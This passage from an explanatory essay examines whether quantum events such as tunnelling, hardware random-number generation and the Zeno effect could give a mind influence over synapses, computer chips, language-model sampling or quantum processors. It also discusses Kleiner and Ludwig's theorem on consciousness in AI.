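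If intention raised the probability of release from 25% to 30%, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 640 impulses in each condition. A rise from 25% to 25.7%, which could still have a large effect across 100,000 synapses, would take about 31,000 impulses in each. Recording both conditions from the same synapse at one impulse per second would take about 17 hours.

Keeping the physical conditions the same would be harder. If release rises with the third power of the calcium concentration, as it roughly does at some synapses when calcium is low, 1% more calcium would raise the release probability from 25% to about 25.8%. The researchers would therefore have to match calcium to much better than 1%. They would also have to match the shape of the impulse, the supply of vesicles and the chemicals that other neurons release nearby. Roland's scans, which Eccles cited in support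 of his theory, showed that even silent thought changes activity across large areas of cortex, which suggests that this matching would be difficult. Removing the synapse from the brain would make its surroundings easier to control, but the experiment could then no longer test the effect of a person's intention.

A positive result would at first suggest that the researchers had missed a physical difference between the conditions. It would become interesting if the effect stayed the same size as they matched the conditions more closely. A negative result would only limit how large the effect could be.

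Neither Eccles nor Schwartz and colleagues report an experiment of this kind, and the scans they cite are far too coarse to replace one. A typical functional scan averages over cubes of brain a few millimetres wide, each containing billions of synapses. Electrodes in the brains of awake surgical patients can record single neurons firing, but not release at one chosen synapse. Fluorescent sensors can detect release in living mice, but researchers would have to infer the animal's intentions from its behaviour.

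Stapp's earlier theory needs a different test, because it leaves the Born rule intact. Researchers would have to find the template for an action and show that greater effort makes the template last longer even when the signals from control regions stay the same. They could try silencing those regions, but the person might then be unable to make the effort.

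## Tunnelling and physical randomness in digital chips

Tunnelling is much easier to find in a computer chip than at a synapse. Electrons tunnel through the insulating layers in transistors, which wastes power, and flash memory depends on tunnelling to store data. Many processors contain a hardware random number generator, a circuit that derives random bits from a physical noise source instead of an algorithm. Whether a single microscopic event can change a bit that the rest of the chip uses depends mainly on how many other events contribute to that bit.

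### Leakage through a transistor's gate

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. A voltage on one electrode, the gate, draws charge into a channel in the silicon below, and current can then flow along the channel. A thin insulating layer keeps current from passing between the gate and the channel. Because a thinner layer gives the gate better control, manufacturers kept thinning it as they made transistors smaller. According to *Intel's Breakthrough in High-K Gate Dielectric Drives Moore's Law Well into the Future* (2004), the layer of silicon dioxide shrank from 100 nm to 1.2 nm, or about five atoms, in three decades.

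Electrons tunnel readily through a layer that thin. In silicon dioxide, the barrier is about 3.1 eV above the electrons' energy, and their effective mass is about 0.42 of their ordinary mass. With these values, the flat-barrier formula implies that removing 0.2 nm, less than one layer of atoms, makes tunnelling about ten times more likely. Halving the thickness from 2.4 to 1.2 nm makes it about a million times more likely.

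Manufacturers avoided this problem by changing the insulating material. The gate's control depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's permittivity (its response to an electric field) divided by its thickness. Hafnium oxide has about five times the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so a 6 nm layer gives the gate about as much control as 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide. Semiconductor Today reports that Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator for its 45 nm chips. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* reports that the new materials cut gate leakage more than 25-fold in one of the two standard types of transistor and more than 1,000-fold in the other.

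The improvement is smaller than the extra thickness alone would suggest because hafnium oxide presents a lower barrier to electrons. The calculations in *Alternative Dielectrics for MOS Transistors* show that a lower barrier can cancel the benefit of high permittivity. In those calculations, materials with a barrier below 1 eV never achieved acceptable leakage.

Each electron tunnels at an unpredictable moment, but the total current is steady. If electrons cross independently and N cross on average, the number typically varies by √N, so the relative variation is 1/√N. Suppose one transistor leaks 5 nanoamperes through its gate. About 31 electrons then cross each nanosecond, give or take 5 or 6, which is a variation of 18%. A chip with 100 million such transistors leaks about 3 billion electrons per nanosecond, and this number varies by only 0.002%.

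Even the 18% variation in a single transistor has no effect on its logic. A typical short wire between transistors might have a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, so charging it to 1 volt takes about 6,200 electrons. Adding or removing one electron changes the voltage by 0.16 millivolts, while turning a 1 into a 0 takes a change of several tenths of a volt. The transistor that drives the wire also replaces electrons that leak away. One tunnelling electron therefore can't change an ordinary logical output.

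A different quantum event, radioactive decay, can flip a bit in a chip's memory. If a radioactive atom in the chip's packaging decays, the alpha particle it emits may free more than a million electrons in the silicon, which is enough to flip the bit.

### Writing to flash memory

Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps data when the power is off. In the classic design, each cell is a transistor with a second gate, the floating gate, buried in the insulator between the channel and the control gate. Electrons stored on the floating gate partly cancel the control gate's effect, so the cell needs a higher voltage to switch on. The chip reads the cell by testing this threshold voltage. Many newer chips store the electrons in an insulating layer instead of a floating gate.

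The oxide that separates the floating gate from the channel is typically about 8 nm thick and can hold stored electrons in place for years. To write to the cell, the chip applies a pulse of roughly 15 to 20 volts to the control gate. The strong electric field tilts the top of the barrier downwards, so an electron has to tunnel through only the first few nanometres of oxide before the field carries it the rest of the way. This is called Fowler–Nordheim tunnelling. In a paper revised in 1985, Kolodny, Nieh and colleagues describe it in an early type of rewritable memory, where the electrons came from one end of the transistor's channel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, both flat and vertically stacked flash memory commonly use it for writing and erasing, and it gradually damages the oxide.

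The current per unit area is

J = AF² exp(−B/F), with B = 4√(2M) U^(3/2)/(3ħq)

F is the electric field in the oxide, U is the height of the barrier, M is the electron's effective mass and q is its charge. For silicon dioxide, with the same barrier and mass as before, A is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ amperes per square volt and B is about 24 volts per nanometre.

If a square cell measures 90 nm on each side and 60% of a 16-volt pulse falls across its 8 nm oxide, the field in the oxide is 1.2 volts per nanometre. About 150 electrons then reach the floating gate in the first microsecond if the field stays constant. A 13.3-volt pulse would move only about two in the same time. Because the current depends so steeply on the field, a design that concentrates the field can work at a lower voltage. Verreck, Rachidi and colleagues (2025) found in simulations of one type of stacked cell that air gaps extending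 into the oxide have this effect.

In the 90 nm cell, each stored electron raises the threshold by about 3 millivolts, so 1,000 electrons raise it by 3 volts. If a pulse moves 1,000 electrons on average and they tunnel independently, the number varies by √1,000, or about 32, which is 3%, and the threshold varies by about 0.1 volts. The true variation is somewhat smaller, because each electron that arrives weakens the field, making the next less likely to tunnel.

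Cells also differ slightly in size and oxide thickness, so the same pulse can affect two cells quite differently. The chip therefore writes in small steps and checks its progress.

1. It applies a short pulse to the control gate.
2. It tests whether the cell's threshold has reached the target.
3. If so, it stops. If not, it raises the voltage by a fixed amount, such as 0.3 volts, and applies another pulse.

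The electrons already stored weaken the field, and the rising voltage makes up for this. After the first few pulses, each pulse therefore raises the threshold by about the size of the voltage step. In the example, a step of 0.3 volts adds about 100 electrons, give or take 10. If the target is 3 volts, the cell's threshold ends up between 3 and about 3.3 volts. If a pulse happens to move too few electrons to reach the target, the chip detects this at the next check and applies another pulse.

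A single electron can still affect this process. If a cell's threshold is 2.999 volts when the chip checks it, the chip applies another pulse and the threshold ends up near 3.3 volts. With one more electron, the threshold would have been 3.002 volts and the chip would have stopped applying pulses. One tunnelling event can therefore change the result of the check, which is a logical output, but the cell stores the same data either way.

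Each electron shifts the threshold more in a smaller cell. If the cell in the example measured 30 nm on each side, one electron would shift its threshold by about 28 millivolts, and about 110 electrons would shift it by 3 volts. Miccoli (2013) lists the small number of electrons and their irregular arrival among the problems of shrinking flash memory further. He adds that single electrons trapped in the oxide make the threshold unstable. The problem is worse in cells that store four bits, which need 16 separate threshold ranges. If a cell's threshold is very close to the edge of its range, one trapped electron can change the value the chip reads, although error correction usually repairs the mistake.

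### Physical sources of random bits

An algorithm that starts from the same number always produces the same output, so generating a secret key requires some unpredictability from outside the algorithm. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025) list ring oscillators, thermal noise, shot noise, jitter and metastability as examples of physical sources of unpredictability in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Shot noise is the variation in a current that arises because electrons cross a barrier one at a time, as they do in gate leakage.

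The table compares three common electronic designs with an optical one.

| Generator | How it produces a bit | Can one microscopic event change the bit? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | A circuit tests whether a noisy voltage is above or below a set level | Only if the voltage is very close to that level |
| Oscillator jitter | A slow clock samples a fast oscillator with slightly irregular timing | Only if the sample comes just as the oscillator switches |
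| Metastable latch | A balanced circuit tips into one of two states | Only if the circuit is very nearly balanced |
| Optical quantum generator | A photon leaves a half-silvered mirror by one of two paths | Yes, because the photon's path determines the bit |

Thermal noise comes from the random motion of electrons in a warm conductor. It amounts to about 13 microvolts across a 10,000-ohm resistor at room temperature, measured over a frequency range of 1 megahertz, so the generator has to amplify it.

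A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, each of which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so the loop never settles. If each cycle takes 1 nanosecond and varies randomly by 1 picosecond, the timing error after a million cycles is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 picoseconds, or one full cycle. Sampling the loop every millisecond would then give a 0 or a 1 almost at random. The design fails if the oscillator locks to the sampling clock. Kelsey, who co-wrote the standard, uses this failure in his slides to show how a simple test for repeated values can detect a fault.

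In the optical design, the photon is in a superposition of the two paths, each with an amplitude of 0.707, and the Born rule gives each path a probability of 50%. Other optical generators measure quantum fluctuations in laser light. Real mirrors and detectors are slightly uneven, so these devices must also correct their raw bits.

The electrons in the electronic designs obey quantum mechanics, but classical statistics describes their thermal noise very accurately. This is because thermal energy at room temperature is about 2,000 times the energy of one quantum at 3 gigahertz. Thermal noise is unpredictable in practice, but this doesn't show that a quantum event determined any particular bit. In the optical design, by contrast, the photon's path is random according to standard quantum theory.

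### From noise to an output bit in an Intel processor

Intel's processors use a metastable latch as a source of randomness. *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012), a review that Intel commissioned, describes an early version. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E306* (2025) lists the same type of source for a recent series of Xeon server processors.

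The latch consists of two inverters, each feeding its output to the other. It has two stable states, in which one side is at 1 and the other at 0. About 3 billion times per second, the circuit puts the latch into an unstable balance between these states, and thermal noise tips it into one of them, which is read as the raw bit.

Manufacturing differences would normally make one state much more likely, so the circuit corrects itself. After each bit, it moves a fixed amount of charge between two capacitors to make the opposite result slightly more likely next time. In the ideal version of the model Hamburg and colleagues used, this correction is a tenth of the typical noise. A perfectly balanced latch that has just produced a 1 then has a 46% chance of producing another. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* explains that the correction must be smaller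 than the noise for the latch to keep returning to its balanced state. The raw bits from pre-production chips were still uneven, typically splitting 56% to 44%.

One electron can sometimes determine a raw bit. If a latch has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, thermal noise shifts its voltage by about 2 millivolts, and one electron shifts it by 0.16 millivolts. An extra electron on one side would then change the result in about 3% of trials. Intel's latch may have a different capacitance, which would change this percentage.

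The raw bits next go through health tests. In the Ivy Bridge version, the rest of the generator runs at 800 megahertz, so it samples only about a quarter of the raw bits. It groups these sampled bits into blocks of 256 and counts six short patterns in each block. For example, a healthy block must contain between 110 and 164 ones, and the sequence 01 must occur between 47 and 83 times. A block of alternating zeros and ones has an acceptable number of ones but contains 01 too many times. About 1% of truly random blocks also fail. Passing doesn't prove that the bits are random, because the output of a good algorithm would pass too. According to Intel (2023), the generator stops issuing numbers if fewer than half of the latest 256 blocks pass.

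The next stage, conditioning, removes the remaining unevenness. According to Intel's 2023 document, each raw bit in one family of server processors has at least 0.6 bits of min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability based on an attacker's best guess. If p is the probability of the most likely value, the min-entropy is −log₂ p, so 0.6 bits means the best guess is right at most 66% of the time. Intel (2025) explains in its guide for programmers that the conditioner uses AES, a standard encryption method, to compress 512 raw bits into 128. At 0.6 bits each, the 512 raw bits contain about 307 bits of min-entropy, well above the 128 the output can hold. The conditioner follows fixed rules, so it can concentrate unpredictability but not create any. NIST warns in its *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* that no other component can make up for a noise source that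 has failed.

The conditioned bits then seed a deterministic generator, which encrypts successive counter values to produce its output. Programs request these numbers with the RDRAND instruction. One seed can supply at most 511 outputs of 128 bits each, although Hamburg and colleagues report that in simulations the Ivy Bridge version reseeded within 22 outputs even under heavy demand. Anyone who knew the generator's internal state could calculate every number it would produce before the next reseeding.

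A single electron can therefore have a large effect on the final output. If it changes one raw bit that goes into a seed, the conditioner's output will certainly change, on average in about half of its 128 bits. The new seed will then change about half of all the bits in up to 511 outputs.

A second instruction, RDSEED, provides numbers whose unpredictability doesn't depend on an earlier seed. The processor compares 128 freshly conditioned bits with 128 bits from the deterministic generator and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. With RDSEED, changing one raw bit directly affects only the 128 bits made from its group of 512.

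## Do the two proposals carry over to a chip?

A single electron can sometimes change a processor's random numbers, but Beck and Eccles's proposal requires more of a site than this, and Stapp's requires something different.

### What the tunnelling proposal needs

Beck and Eccles's proposal needs an uncertain event with a substantial probability, because raising a chance from one in a trillion to two in a trillion would have almost no effect. The outcome must also affect what the system does next, and an intention must shift the probabilities of many such events in the same direction at once. The table applies these requirements to a synapse and to three parts of a chip.

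| Site | One uncertain event with a substantial probability? | Effect on later processing? | Many events acting together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Release follows about a quarter to a third of impulses, but nobody has found a quantum trigger | Small: one release slightly changes the receiving cell's voltage | Yes: a pyramidal cell combines signals from about 10,000 synapses |
| Gate insulator | No: dozens of electrons may cross each nanosecond, and only the total matters | Almost none: one electron changes a wire's voltage by about 0.16 millivolts | No: each circuit restores its own output |
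| Flash cell | Rarely: one electron matters only at the edge of a voltage range | Rare, and error correction usually repairs it | No: each cell stores a separate value |
| Random number generator | Yes: each raw bit has roughly even odds, and one electron or photon can sometimes decide it | Large: one raw bit can change about half the output | Not in a chosen direction: conditioning scrambles the bits |

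Digital circuits pull every voltage back towards the level that represents 0 or 1 at each step, so small disturbances die out, whereas in a neuron small signals from many synapses add up.

The random number generator is the strongest candidate because its designers intend a microscopic fluctuation to determine the output. It also has an advantage over the synapse, since a single event can have a large effect on its own.

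### One random draw in a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text by calculating a probability for each possible next word (or, in most models, each token, which is a word or part of a word). Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job, and it calculates a probability of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and begins the answer with "yes" if the number is below 0.6 and "no" otherwise, so draws of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite answers. It adds the chosen word to the text and uses the longer text to calculate the next probabilities, so the explanation that follows will usually support whichever answer came up.

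The draw is a string of bits. The first bit determines whether the number is above or below 0.5, and reversing it moves the number by 0.5. Numbers between 0.1 and 0.5 move from the "yes" range to the "no" range, and numbers above 0.6 move from "no" to "yes", so reversing the bit changes the answer 80% of the time. If a physical generator supplied the bit directly, one microscopic event could determine the advice.

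In practice, most programs draw their numbers from a seeded algorithm, so physical randomness usually enters much earlier. A hardware generator may supply the seed hours before anyone types the question. In that case, a mind that wanted the answer "no" would have to influence the generator before there was a question to answer. If a researcher sets the seed by hand to make the results repeatable, the draws contain no physical randomness.

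Conditioning is another obstacle. Suppose a mind raised the chance of a 1 in every raw bit from 50% to 51%. A group of 512 raw bits would contain about five extra ones, but Intel's conditioner would compress them into 128 output bits with no measurable bias, because the raw bits would still have about 497 bits of min-entropy, far more than the output can hold. To get a "no", the mind would have to pick a pattern of raw bits that happened to produce a draw above 0.6 after encryption. Making ones more likely in general wouldn't help, whereas making release more likely across a neuron's excitatory synapses makes the neuron more likely to fire.

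An interactionist could reply that a mind aims at a result and doesn't need to know the steps, just as a person can raise an arm without knowing about synapses. But if a mind can secure a result whatever the steps in between, the details of the site hardly matter, including those that led Beck and Eccles to choose the synapse.

Some settings remove the draw. Many programs let the user adjust a "temperature" T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the odds stay at 60 to 40. At T = 0.5 the chance of "yes" is 69%, and at T = 0.1 it is 98%. At T = 0 the program simply takes the more likely word, though answers can still vary a little because a busy server may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If a mind could act only through the draw, setting T to 0 would prevent it from acting without altering the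 calculation that produced 0.6 and 0.4.

A computer would at least be convenient for testing such an influence. The program can restore the same starting state for every trial and output the expected probabilities. If something raised the probability of "no" from 40% to 41%, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 9,600 draws. Parapsychologists have run many experiments on whether people can influence random number generators, but they have not found an effect that other laboratories could reliably reproduce. An excess of "no" answers from a language model would first suggest a faulty generator or a programming error.

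### Reading a stored bit

Stapp's proposal requires a quantum state that would otherwise change, measurements repeated quickly enough to slow that change, and mental effort that controls the rate of measurement.

In a processor's fast memory, a pair of inverters holds each bit, as in Intel's latch. If a disturbance lowers a voltage from 1 volt to 0.9, the circuit draws current from the power supply and restores it. The bit also constantly leaves a record in its surroundings. An electron in silicon at room temperature typically travels for only about 10⁻¹³ seconds between collisions. If 0 and 1 differ by about 6,200 electrons, as they do for 1 femtofarad at 1 volt, interference between them would disappear in roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. A 3-gigahertz processor that read the bit on every cycle would do so about every 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, an interval about 20 million times longer. Even if the bit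 could tunnel from 0 to 1, the formula for an electron under fast decoherence implies that these readings would slow the tunneling by only about one part in 20 million.

A computer's main memory resembles the Zeno effect more closely because the chip repeatedly reads its data, but it preserves the data by rewriting them. Each bit is stored as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip reads and rewrites every bit, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Reading alone drains the capacitor, so a chip that only read its bits would lose them sooner. The leak also grows roughly in proportion to the time, not its square, so refreshing the capacitor more often hardly changes the total charge that the power supply has to replace.

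Mental effort would have no obvious role in either kind of memory. Clock circuits and programs determine when the chip reads each bit, and a pattern stays in memory until something overwrites it or the power fails.

### Quantum processors

Engineers build quantum processors to preserve superpositions. Their basic unit, the qubit, is in many machines a superconducting circuit with two usable energy levels. If the gap between the levels is one quantum of 5 gigahertz and the circuit is at 0.02 kelvin, the gap is 12 times the thermal energy. At room temperature, the thermal energy would be more than 1,000 times the gap. Good qubits of this kind keep their superpositions for 100 microseconds or longer, and measuring one can take less than a microsecond.

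An engineer could therefore apply a weak signal that would move a qubit from 0 to 1 in 50 microseconds, and measure the qubit ten times during that time. In the ideal case, all ten measurements would give 0 in 78% of runs, as with the particle in the box.

Donald argues that the Zeno effect can occur physically only in circumstances that someone has set up very carefully. He makes the point against Johnjoe McFadden, who invoked the effect in 2000 to solve problems in biology. A quantum processor provides such circumstances, including the measuring hardware that, as de Barros objects, a mind can't produce for itself. But engineers choose what the processor measures, and a control program on conventional electronics sets the timing. For Stapp's mechanism to operate, something would have to make extra measurements that weren't in the program. Engineers could look for the unexplained loss of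 interference that these would cause.

Whether consciousness requires quantum physics is a separate question. *The Limits to Machine Consciousness* (Kak, 2017) examines the Zeno effect and decoherence as background to its claim that awareness is not computable. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) considers the view that consciousness requires quantum computation, and says that whether this would rule out digital consciousness depends on whether quantum computation counts as digital. Even if awareness is not computable or consciousness requires quantum computation, it does not follow that a mind could control a qubit.

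### Stapp on machines and inanimate objects

Stapp argued in *Why Classical Mechanics Cannot Naturally Accommodate Consciousness But Quantum Mechanics Can* (1995) that classical and quantum mechanics differ in the kind of information a brain state contains and in how that information affects what happens next. Although classical logic describes what a computer chip does, the chip is made of quantum matter, just as a brain is, so the argument would rule out consciousness in a chip only with a further premise about which quantum features matter. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (1995) replied that the difference between the theories was irrelevant to the problem of consciousness.

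Donald points out that Stapp's quantum events also occur in inanimate objects, and says Stapp must therefore explain when they happen there. In their debate, Stapp replies that his approach, like the orthodox interpretations, focuses mainly on human beings. Schwartz and colleagues write that systems able to exploit the Zeno effect have a "tremendous advantage" over those that can't. This wording could include machines, but it provides no rule for identifying which ones qualify.

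According to Bourget, such a rule would have to settle when Process 1 applies, which question it poses and where the measurement occurs. Without those answers, Stapp's theory doesn't determine whether Process 1 ever happens in a computer or only in the brain of the person who reads the screen.

### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

A more general argument covers any theory in which consciousness changes how a system develops over time. It first appeared in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023). *The case for neurons* (Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig, 2024) summarises it roughly as follows.

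1. Engineers verify processors to ensure that they prevent or suppress any effect that would change their computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes that system's computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

Consciousness is dynamically relevant if conscious systems develop differently than a theory that omits consciousness would predict. Kleiner and Ludwig compare it to the load in a car, which changes how the car moves, unlike the colour of the seats. Chip verification includes simulating the design and testing the finished product. Kleiner and Ludwig mention tunnelling through the gate insulator as an effect engineers must control.

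The second premise is too simple, because consciousness might move electrons without changing any bits. The formal proof deals with this by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, not on what happens at lower levels. Suppose a conscious chip's electrons depart from quantum theory but every bit comes out as specified. If the electrons had obeyed quantum theory exactly, the computation would have been the same, so the chip would still have been conscious. But then a conscious system would have followed quantum theory exactly, which contradicts dynamical relevance.

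A dualist could reject the assumption and hold that a mind attaches to particular hardware, regardless of what that hardware computes. Such a mind might disturb the electrons in a transistor, but it would never change the text on the screen.

Kleiner and Ludwig don't claim to have established dynamical relevance. One reason they give for it is that experiments on consciousness rely on reports, such as pressing a button, which wouldn't be evidence of consciousness if consciousness had no effect on them. But if consciousness is a brain process, or always accompanies one, a report can be reliable without any departure from physics.

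They also present dynamical relevance as neutral between materialism and dualism, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. A resistor's temperature affects how quickly a capacitor discharges through it, so temperature is relevant to a circuit model that omits it. This doesn't imply that temperature causes departures from quantum theory, which already covers heat. A materialist can likewise say that consciousness is relevant to a brain model that omits it, but not to the complete physics. The proof requires a departure from quantum theory, so the theorem applies mainly to views that reject causal closure, including those of Eccles and Stapp.

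### Faults, random components and quantum computers

Verification is never complete. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and testing an adding circuit on all of them at a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that the remaining faults are probably mostly random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. An interactionist could still claim that the influence appears only when a large AI system is running, so that laboratory tests would miss it. A better reply than the test results is that the circuits restore their voltages at every step, which suppresses small disturbances whatever program is running.

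Another objection is that the theorem absurdly implies that no deterministic system can be conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig deny this. On their account, a system cannot be conscious if its design forces it to follow a specification independent of consciousness, and a deterministic brain has no such design.

Random components leave more room for consciousness to have an effect. Kleiner and Ludwig say that if engineers verified a processor that computes with probabilities, consciousness could affect which outcomes occurred but not their probabilities. In the two-word example, it could determine which runs gave "no", as long as "no" came up 40% of the time. They doubt that this is enough freedom for the systematic effects one would expect, and the dilemma over the Born rule supports their doubt.

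Real tests of random components are less strict than this. A mind could raise the proportion of ones from 50% to 52% without much changing how many blocks passed Intel's health tests, although conditioning would then hide the bias.

For quantum computers, Kleiner and Ludwig's answer depends on whether consciousness is involved in measurement. If it causes collapse, verification might allow it a systematic effect, because any check on a quantum computer will probably have to take measurement for granted. If it is not involved, they expect verification to exclude its effects, as in a conventional chip.

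The theorem also implies that if an AI system on a verified chip says it is conscious, consciousness can't be the cause of the statement. If it were, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and by the theorem the system would not be conscious.

### An opening without a mind, and a mind without an opening

A chip could have a mind even if that mind had no way to influence the chip. Campero and colleagues point out that dualism allows this. Chalmers has argued that the right computational organisation might be enough for consciousness because of a psychophysical law, a law of nature that links physical states to experiences. A language model with its temperature set to zero could then be conscious, even though it would make no random draws for its mind to influence.

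Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, also separate the question from randomness. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on causal organisation that a system has regardless of how anyone labels its states, and that researchers can test by intervening in the system. In their view, digital hardware neither rules out such organisation nor guarantees it. They leave open whether a chip's physical activity meets their conditions, and mention Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem as one of the challenges.

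An optical random number generator produces bits whose values standard quantum theory does not determine, yet nobody takes this as a sign that it has a mind. Even a conscious machine containing such a generator might have no more influence over the photons than a person has over the atoms in a Geiger counter.
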